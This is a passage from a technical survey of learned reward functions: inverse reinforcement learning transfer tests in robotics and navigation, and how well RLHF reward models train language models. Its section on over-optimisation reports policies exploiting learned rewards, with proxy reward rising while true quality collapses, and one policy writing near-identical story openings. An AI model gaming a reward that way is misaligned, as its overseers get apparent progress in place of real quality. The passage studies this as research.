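The method fits one reward network to ten demonstrations per task, using the maximum-entropy model. In each update, an exact planner computes the best policy for the current reward on a map of the house. The update adjusts the reward as in the taxi model, by comparing where the demonstrator and this policy spend their time. The reward network receives only the images and the command, so it can also score situations in an unmapped house.

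The researchers compared this with three alternatives. The first is a cloned policy with almost the same network design. The second is GAIL with the exact planner in place of reinforcement learning, and its discriminator then serves as the reward. The third, regression, trains the reward network directly on the true reward, which shows how well the network could do with perfect information. For every reward function, the exact planner then computed the best policy in each test house, so a weak optimiser can't explain any of these success rates (in percent, averaged over three seeds):

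| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL with exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Learned reward | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The cloned policy fails on most of its training tasks, so its low score in new houses is only partly a failure to generalise. The researchers trained it on the optimal policy's exact action probabilities, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain the failure. They suspect that one policy has trouble learning many houses at once. The cloned policy has no map or memory and must choose a direction from the current images alone, although two hallways can look the same and require opposite turns.

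The planner, by contrast, has the map of every house, including the new ones. This gives the learned reward an advantage that has little to do with how well it describes the goal. GAIL's discriminator isn't meant to describe the goal, but with the planner it still beats cloning by 19.8 points in new houses, which gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage. The learned reward adds another 8.1 points. A clone with a map or a memory would be a fairer baseline.

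GAIL and the learned reward tie on the training tasks and, as expected, differ in new houses. But the 8.1-point gap there is only about 14 of 173 tasks, and the researchers don't report the spread between seeds. On new navigation tasks in familiar houses, GAIL was slightly ahead, with 50.4 percent against 47.8.

Regression fails on 13.9 percent of the training tasks even though it learned from the true reward, partly because some commands are ambiguous. A house may have two beds, for example, and the command doesn't specify which one. Its success rate drops another 20.4 points in new houses, so recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar rooms is hard even with perfect training data. The learned reward's success rate drops 30.5 points. Its gap to regression, which comes from having to infer the reward from demonstrations, grows from 19.2 points in training to 29.3 in new houses. A common error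 was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

### Replacing the planner with trial and error

A robot in an unmapped house can't use an exact planner, so the researchers also trained policies on the same rewards with DQN, which learns by trial and error and doesn't need a map.

| Reward | Optimiser | Training tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Exact planner | 66.9 | 36.4 |
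| Learned | DQN | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Learned | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| Regression | Exact planner | 86.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression | DQN | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Regression | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 57.5 |

Without shaping, DQN does about equally badly on both rewards, although one is far more accurate. This is mainly because DQN explores by taking occasional random actions, which almost never complete a household task. An agent choosing randomly among four actions would make ten particular moves in a row about once in a million attempts. In new houses, DQN with the learned reward scores 8.0 percent, no better than the clone's 8.5, so the learned reward's whole advantage over cloning depended on the planner.

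To make exploration easier, the researchers added potential-based shaping with the optimal value function, which they could compute only because they had maps of the houses. On the training tasks, this restored 60 percent of what the regressed reward had lost in the switch to DQN, but only 8 percent of what the learned reward had lost, so exploration can't be the learned reward's only problem.

Fu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned reward cause the failure. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and an error in the network adds 0.1 for every step the agent spends beside a certain window. With a discount of 0.99, reaching the goal after 15 steps is worth 8.6, and spending all 30 steps at the window is worth 2.6. The planner compares the two and goes to the goal, but a DQN agent that has never reached the goal learns to stay at the window. Plots of the learned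 rewards show many small irregularities of this kind. Fitting the reward to demonstrations doesn't remove them, because they don't change the best policy.

### Written instructions in real buildings

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, repeated the comparison on Room-2-Room, a set of routes through 90 real buildings with instructions written by people. Exact planning wasn't practical there, so they trained the household method's policy and reward together, using AIRL and a sampling-based optimiser. Cloning did better, reaching the goal 44.5 percent of the time in familiar buildings and 30.0 percent in new ones, compared with 35.9 and 21.6 percent for the household method.

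This doesn't refute the argument for rewards, because the policies were tested in the new buildings without retraining. The instructions also favour cloning because they average 29 words and often describe the route, whereas the household commands named only the goal.

Zhou and Small's method includes practice in the new buildings, without new demonstrations or human instructions. A cloned policy wanders through the building, and a program generates instructions that fit the policy's routes. The reward and the policy then continue training on these examples. After a million steps, success in new buildings rose from 35.7 to 49.1 percent. Because the reward was also trained on the new examples, the gain doesn't show that the old reward carried over. Training a clone on the same examples would show how much of the gain came from the examples alone.

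### Moved walls and disabled legs

The standard transfer tests for adversarially learned rewards are the two Fu and colleagues used for AIRL: the maze with a moved wall and the ant with two disabled front legs. A healthy ant can run sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests and added their own method, EAIRL. The table gives mean true returns over five runs. Its years refer to the two papers, whose returns aren't directly comparable.

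| What moves to the new environment | Maze, 2017 | Ant, 2017 | Maze, 2018 | Ant, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| EAIRL reward, state and action | – | – | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 | – | – |

In the 2017 maze, AIRL's state-only reward trains a policy almost as good as one trained on the true reward. AIRL's reward that also depends on the action does no better than transferring GAIL's policy unchanged. That reward still favors the old route, which the wall now blocks, much as the corridor's table of advantages kept rewarding "right" after the controls were swapped.

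The state-only reward reached about 41 percent of the true reward's score on the ant in both papers. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the true reward's penalty for forceful movements. A reward that depends only on the state can't include this penalty, so the ant moves too violently and sometimes flips over.

The EAIRL reward, which can depend on the action, reached 81 percent. EAIRL encourages the policy to seek states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. This is meant to stop the policy from staying too close to the demonstrations while it generates the reward's training data.

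EAIRL's success is consistent with the AIRL paper's theorem that a reward which works under all possible dynamics can depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved this for tasks whose true reward depends only on the state, and a penalty on forceful movements breaks that condition. A single altered ant is also a much weaker test than all possible dynamics.

Other researchers had less success with AIRL. *f-IRL* (2020) tested it on the disabled ant, couldn't match the published performance, and used the published figures for comparison instead. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant that failed to relearn walking on an altered ant and gave very uneven results in the maze. The settings weren't tuned for each task, and the paper suggests that the particular leg sizes in the original test may have made relearning easier.

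The reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL may explain some of the disagreement. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares PPO, which trains on fresh experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. The researchers learned a reward with each algorithm, then used both algorithms to train new policies on each reward. In the shifted maze, the rewards learned with PPO trained good policies with either algorithm, and those learned with SAC trained poor policies with either. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern. The poor policies in the maze therefore came from the learned reward, whereas in the household experiment the algorithm used to train the new policy made almost all the difference.

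### A discriminator that forgets

The AIRL rewards in PointMaze trained poor new policies even when the maze stayed the same, possibly because the discriminator could no longer judge the behaviour of untrained policies. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) found direct evidence of this problem in GAIL. They saved the discriminator every five rounds while GAIL learned to run in HalfCheetah, then tested all the saved versions on the behaviour of a separate policy as it learned from the true reward. Early discriminators distinguished poor running from the expert's. The final ones often didn't, and gave poor running more reward than good running.

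Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new data.

DARL averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators. It also removes information from the discriminator's input that would help predict the next state, which makes it harder for the reward to depend on the old dynamics. The tests used four simulated robots, with gravity varying between about half and almost twice normal. New policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and at least as well as GAIL's old policy used without retraining. New policies trained on rewards from ordinary GAIL and AIRL did not work.

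Luo and colleagues also counted how often the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction from one policy update to the next. They did so in 91 to 94 percent of updates for DARL, depending on the robot, but in only 29 to 61 percent for AIRL's state-only reward, which is little better than chance even at the top of that range.

Averaging the discriminators isn't enough when the dynamics change. Without the step that removes information about the next state, DARL could still train a policy in HalfCheetah under normal gravity, but it learned nothing when gravity varied. Forgetting and dependence on the old dynamics are therefore separate problems, and a reward can have both.

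### New starting points and goals

An environment can also change while its dynamics stay the same, for instance when a robot arm has to reach places outside the demonstrated range. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods overfit in this situation. These methods raise the reward along the demonstrated paths and lower it elsewhere, so a policy that starts far from those paths gets little guidance.

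BC-IRL trains the reward according to its effect on a policy. The policy takes one learning step on the current reward, and the algorithm measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's. It then adjusts the reward so that the same learning step would have brought the actions closer. The policy explores while it learns, so the reward has to be useful in places the demonstrator never visited.

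In one experiment, a point has to move to the centre of a plane. The four demonstrations approach from different directions and form an X. AIRL learned a reward that is high on the X and low everywhere else, while BC-IRL's reward rises towards the centre from all sides. New policies with new starting points ended an average of 0.04 from the goal with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. With three times as much training, the AIRL distance fell to 0.08, so AIRL's reward peaked near the right place but was hard to learn from.

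The main test used a simulated robot arm and 100 demonstrations, with goals inside a cube 20 centimetres wide. Szot and colleagues then drew goals from larger cubes and measured how often the arm came within 10 centimetres of the goal. Success rates are in percent:

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy on BC-IRL reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| New policy on AIRL reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
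| AIRL policy, unchanged | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Cloned policy, unchanged | 86 | 56 | 35 |

In the 40-centimetre cube, which has eight times the original volume, retraining on either learned reward works far better than reusing a policy unchanged. In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the original volume, policies retrained on AIRL's reward do no better than the cloned policy, even though they were trained on the new goals and the clone was not. A learned reward, like a policy, can fail outside its training range, and retraining on it then doesn't help.

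### When transfer is possible in principle

Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment can't fully determine the reward. In the corridor, the demonstrator always presses "right". A reward for reaching the goal explains this, but so does a reward for pressing "right". A second corridor with swapped controls would distinguish the two rewards, because there the demonstrator presses "left". Demonstrations also provide no information about the reward in places the agent can't reach, which matters if someone later removes a wall.

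Two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. If the controls in the second corridor failed only occasionally, the demonstrator would still press "right" and a learner would find out very little. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference by the angles between the two sets of dynamics, treated as geometric spaces. The smallest angle is always zero, but the larger the second-smallest is, the better the guarantee that the learned reward will work in a new environment.

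Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments for the demonstrations. In a robotics lab, changing the friction or weight of an object may be cheap compared with paying a skilled operator to demonstrate the task again. Their aim is to minimise the regret in the worst environment from a given set $\mathcal P$:

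$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[G_P(\pi_P(R))-G_P(\pi_P(\hat R))\big]$$

Here $\pi_P(\hat R)$ is the best policy for the learned reward in environment $P$, $\pi_P(R)$ is the best policy for the true reward, and $G_P$ is the true return in $P$, including a bonus for varied actions.

The learner first collects demonstrations in every environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide where it collects more. It then asks for demonstrations wherever the best policy depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Villin and colleagues proved that the worst regret after $n$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

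The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. In environments outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. The theory also applies only to the best policy for the learned reward, so it doesn't cover the failure in the household experiment, where DQN never found that policy.

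### Reusing rewards on robots

Recent robotics research gives the reward function an input that varies less between settings. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) argue that rewards learned from demonstrations often fail in new settings because they rely on accidental features of the training data. Their method matches each new situation to a training situation that calls for the same behaviour, then uses the reward learned there.

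*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests a larger change. The researchers built a model of which variables affect the reward in 20 tasks for a simulated hand with many fingers. They used it to write rewards for single-arm robots in a different simulator, without collecting any data there. The success rates were 64 percent for picking up a cube, 89 percent for opening a cabinet door and 80 percent for turning a tap. However, they chose three tasks whose relevant variables were already in the model, so the test doesn't show what happens when a new task depends on a variable outside it.

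*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FLORA, a system that learned rewards for a real robot arm from five demonstrations of each task: inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a light bulb. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and the objects and expresses their positions relative to the objects, so moving the camera should make little difference. A language model writes a short program that turns these positions into a measure of progress, and a separate search tunes the numbers in the program. The rewards kept working without retraining when the researchers changed the objects, their positions or the camera's viewpoint, though the robot's policy still had to learn by practice.

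FLORA uses the progress measure as a potential, so an error in it shouldn't change which policy is best. With plain shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same shaped return as one that never picked it up. The researchers therefore added milestones that preserve credit for partial progress, in a form they prove leaves the best policies unchanged. But the potential only adds guidance to a success signal, so the new setting still has to provide that signal, a requirement the fruit bowl detector was supposed to avoid.

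## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the user's prompt, and the whole answer usually counts as a single action. The standard training recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which is behaviour cloning. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly:

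$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

Nobody has a true reward for good answers in general, so researchers substitute benchmarks, human judges, or a second, usually larger reward model.

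### Three ways to test a reward model

The easiest test to run is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Benchmarks make the test harder by adding wrong answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1 percent.

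Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without training anything. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks one. If the language model solves a problem 30 percent of the time, at least one of 16 answers is right 99.7 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would raise the success rate to that level, and one that picks at random would leave it at 30 percent.

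Reinforcement learning is the rollout test, and it requires the most compute of the three. Its results depend on both the order of the reward model's scores and how far apart they are, while accuracy and best-of-N depend only on the order.

### Accurate but slow

Suppose a model writes three answers to a prompt equally often, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | True reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
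|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

The first reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, and the second gets B and C the wrong way round. Policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this stage, make an answer more likely if it scores above the language model's current average, in proportion to the difference. That average is 0.5 under both reward models. Answer A scores 0.02 above it under the first and 0.5 above it under the second, so the second gives an update towards A that is 25 times as large. Despite the second model's error on B and C, in the simplest version of the algorithm the true reward rises 12.5 times as fast at first with the second model as with the first.

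Multiplying the accurate scores by 25 would solve the problem in this example. But a reward model also scores answers that this language model never writes. If the scale has to include 1 for a brilliant answer and −1 for gibberish, the scores for A, B and C may still be close together.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers the policy writes. It is about 0.0003 for the accurate reward model in the example and 0.17 for the other. They proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

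$$\big(\text{reward variance of the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds for both the learned reward and the true reward, and it doesn't depend on accuracy. When the scores are nearly equal, the training signal is close to zero, and Razin and colleagues showed that it can't grow quickly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also proves that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly trains it fast. The second only has to score one good answer far above all the others. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The result doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy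 quickly and others slowly.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a larger reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from an existing collection of answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five fitted models, the squeezed reward and the true reward.

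| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on collected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Although the squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, it trained a worse policy than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This is the same kind of advantage as in the games and robot tasks, and it comes from the short training. With longer training, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and some may get worse.

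After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in ordinary use.

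The training algorithm matters too. The main experiments used RLOO, which only subtracts an average from the scores. GRPO, the algorithm in the random-reward experiments, usually also divides them by their standard deviation within each group of answers. In the three-answer example, both reward models would then push A equally hard, and the accurate one would have the advantage. But dividing by a tiny standard deviation also magnifies any noise in the scores.

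### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so a reward model can suit one policy but not another. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and everything else the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes that answer learns quickly, but one that almost never writes it gets little guidance.

Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models on several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward models had scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on the original RewardBench. Different starting policies did best with different reward models. The lowest-scoring model's rewards had the highest variance for every policy, and it produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

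The starting policy also determines which errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors in a reward model into harmful, benign and beneficial. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes is benign, because it hardly affects training. Scoring a bad answer lower than it deserves is usually benign too, because training was already making that answer less likely.

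An error can be beneficial when it concerns a mediocre answer. Suppose the starting policy writes these three answers:

| Answer | Probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.6 |
| Bad | 69% | 0 |

Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer with probability 0.01 and a mediocre one with probability 0.3. Their true rewards are 1 and 0.6, and every other answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.19. In the simplest case, training pushes each answer up or down by its probability times its reward's distance from the average. The push is 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008 for the excellent answer and 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123 for the mediocre one, about 15 times as large. As the mediocre answer takes over, the average approaches 0.6 and progress slows. Shang and colleagues proved that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre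 answer 0, only the excellent answer is above average, so it is the only one pushed up.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning if the starting policy produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones. They also designed versions of pairwise accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predict the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

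### The verdict depends on when training stops

Variance explains how fast a policy improves, but a separate problem appears after it has improved for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model trains for a long time against a learned reward. The learned reward can keep rising while quality, measured by a separate standard, gets worse, as with the Atari agents trained on frozen rewards. Over-optimisation is training past the point where that quality peaks.

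Many newer reward models are generative, meaning that a language model reads two answers and writes which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied such judges for creative writing. They first trained a large judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs and served as the true reward, which they call "Gold". They then trained smaller judges on its labels. Some wrote only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first.

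The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. In the online version, the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories, and the judge picks the better story in each pair. Every ten steps, the researchers had Gold compare the policy's stories with others and turned the results into Elo ratings.

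Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size than judges that wrote only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. With more training, one judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 to 82.3 percent, but the later version trained a worse policy.

The clearest case of over-optimisation involves 4-billion-parameter judges and policies. Training the reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60 to 83 percent. The policy trained with it peaked at 803 Elo, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the original judge scored 542 at that step. Training the judge would therefore seem to have helped if researchers compared the policies at their peaks, but to have hurt if they compared them at step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point fall means that Gold would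 prefer the peak policy's story to the step-460 policy's about 85 percent of the time.

Accuracy wasn't irrelevant, however. With a policy of 4 billion parameters and judges that wrote only a verdict, peak ratings rose from 1488 to 1549 to 1719 as the judge grew from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters. (These ratings come from a different pool of policies, so they aren't comparable with the 803.)

The experiment also can't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse trainer, because the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised learning. Gold writes only verdicts, so it may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the story from the verdict-only judge's policy 42 times, which is close to chance. High ratings could also hide repetitive writing. In one setting, 94 percent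 of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar divergence on general tasks. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained separately with two judges of comparable benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving while the other's average score across general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following collapsed. Comparisons of reward models should therefore show the policy's scores throughout training. Reporting only the peak assumes that someone can identify it, which requires a better measure of quality than the reward being tested.

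### How well do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

They then trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores trained weaker policies, but above that range, scores did not predict policy quality. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, as long as their base model and prompts matched the policy's. Policy performance dropped most when the reward model was built on a different base model. Several of these reward models had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy. Using different prompts for the reward model and the policy also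 hurt performance. Other benchmarks, too, predicted best-of-N performance well and reinforcement learning performance poorly.

These results may make the reward models look more alike than they are. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed could score as well as one that stayed good.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Each test pairs two generally good answers, only one of which meets that user's requirements. They ranked six reward models by accuracy, by best-of-N performance and by the performance of policies trained against them with PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For accuracy on two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were only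 0.09 for best-of-N, and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs. This makes the accuracy ranking more reliable, but the comparison still includes only six reward models.

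### Changing only the reward model

A cleaner design varies only the reward model. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four generative judges from the same base model by different methods. The paper's own method, EnGRICH, also checks a judge's written critique against points that human critics raised. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of the same policy on the same prompts for 100 GRPO steps. The first column below is the judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The others are the policy's scores on three tests of how well it follows instructions and answers open-ended requests.

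| Judge | Judge's accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

Here the policy trained with the most accurate judge scored highest on every test. The other three judges differ by less than a point in accuracy, and their policies differ by less than a point on each test, so their ranking is weak evidence. Training with any of these three also made the policy slightly worse on IFEval, which tests precise instructions such as length limits. That drop would not appear in results from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 alone.

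The design has two limitations. Training stopped after 100 steps, so a reward model could look good even if its policy would have collapsed later. All the policies also started from the same model, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. A fuller test would repeat the comparison from several starting models, with several seeds each, and measure the policies at several points in training.

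Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, varied whether the reward model kept learning while the policy trained. In text-based household tasks, continued learning raised the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 47.0 to 52.4 percent and the policy's success rate from 51.1 to 55.6 percent. The gains were smaller on computer tasks, where accuracy rose from 86.0 to 88.7 percent and success from 48.3 to 49.6 percent. Accuracy and policy success rose together in both cases, but researchers would need to train a new policy with the final reward model before crediting it with the result.

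### Fine-tuning as the cloning baseline

A policy trained with a reward model should also outperform one fine-tuned on example answers, the alternative that takes the fewest resources. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a model trained with ordinary DPO scored 60.3. The best policy trained with a reward model scored slightly higher than the DPO model, which put it more than six points above the starting model. The DPO model is the closer comparison because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, while the starting model was not trained on that data.

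Ordinary (offline) DPO fits the policy directly to a fixed set of human preferences. It is surprising that fitting a reward model to the same preferences first helps at all, because this step can only lose information, and new answers from the policy add no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that both methods produce the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the same preferences as the policy.

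In practice, training with a reward model and training directly on preferences produced different policies. Swamy and colleagues trained two groups of Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the first with offline DPO. For the second, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. Both groups used the same human preferences, starting model, loss and number of training steps. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the second group's summaries. Training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already been trained directly on the preferences, and the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points in win rate when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data.

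Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from extra computer-labelled examples. The benefit also remained when every training summary came from a single model, so it did not depend on varied data.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward can be learned from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward. The theory of behavioral cloning includes the same argument about demonstrations.

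If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the reward model added about one point at most. It added nothing when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. Judging is no easier than writing in that task, because a judge would have to know the reference to apply the rule, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it.

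Results differ on whether making the reward model larger than the policy helps. In Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. In the story-writing experiments, making the judge larger than the policy still helped. The results may differ because stories are harder to judge than summaries, but the studies also used their reward models differently, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

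Neither group in the summary experiment is a pure cloning baseline, because offline DPO also learns from rejected answers. One stricter test would fine-tune a copy of the model on the preferred answers alone. Another would learn a reward from example answers and compare the result with cloning the same examples. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to the second test. It proves that fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for each word or word fragment, then extracts that reward from the fine-tuned model and uses it to train the model further, without preference data. The resulting models consistently beat the fine-tuned ones on instruction-following tests.

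The comparison should also include skills outside the training task. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. A fine-tuned model can therefore match a reward-trained model on the target task and still be the worse choice.

### Adversarial imitation for language models

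Adversarial imitation can use the same example answers as fine-tuning. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that some existing methods already work this way. In self-play fine-tuning, a model learns to prefer the example answers to its own. This is in effect a game between a reward and a policy. The game is simpler than in robotics because the model's answer doesn't create a new situation it has to respond to.

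That simplicity may remove the usual benefit of learning from the consequences of one's own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues proved that a linear version of self-play fine-tuning makes, on average, the same updates as ordinary fine-tuning. The part of the update that comes from the model's own answers is equivalent to rewarding every answer equally, so it averages to zero.

A separate discriminator avoids this equivalence because it can learn a simpler rule than the policy. PARED, a method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), alternates between retraining a discriminator on the policy's recent answers and training the policy on $\ln D$, with a KL penalty to keep the policy from moving too far. If judging answers is easier than writing them, PARED should learn more from the same examples than fine-tuning does.

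*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program that checks whether an answer is correct with a discriminator that rewards answers for resembling human ones. The discriminator covers qualities that nobody specified in advance, and it doesn't need to capture the whole goal because the program covers what can be verified. Measuring what the discriminator adds requires comparing the resulting policy with one trained on the program alone and one fine-tuned on the same human examples. To find out whether the discriminator is a useful reward by itself, researchers would have to freeze it and train a new model with it as the only reward.

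## Can a reward be scored without training a policy?

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the optimiser. When experimenters know the true reward, it seems simpler to compare each candidate with it directly, for example by averaging the difference between their values over many transitions.

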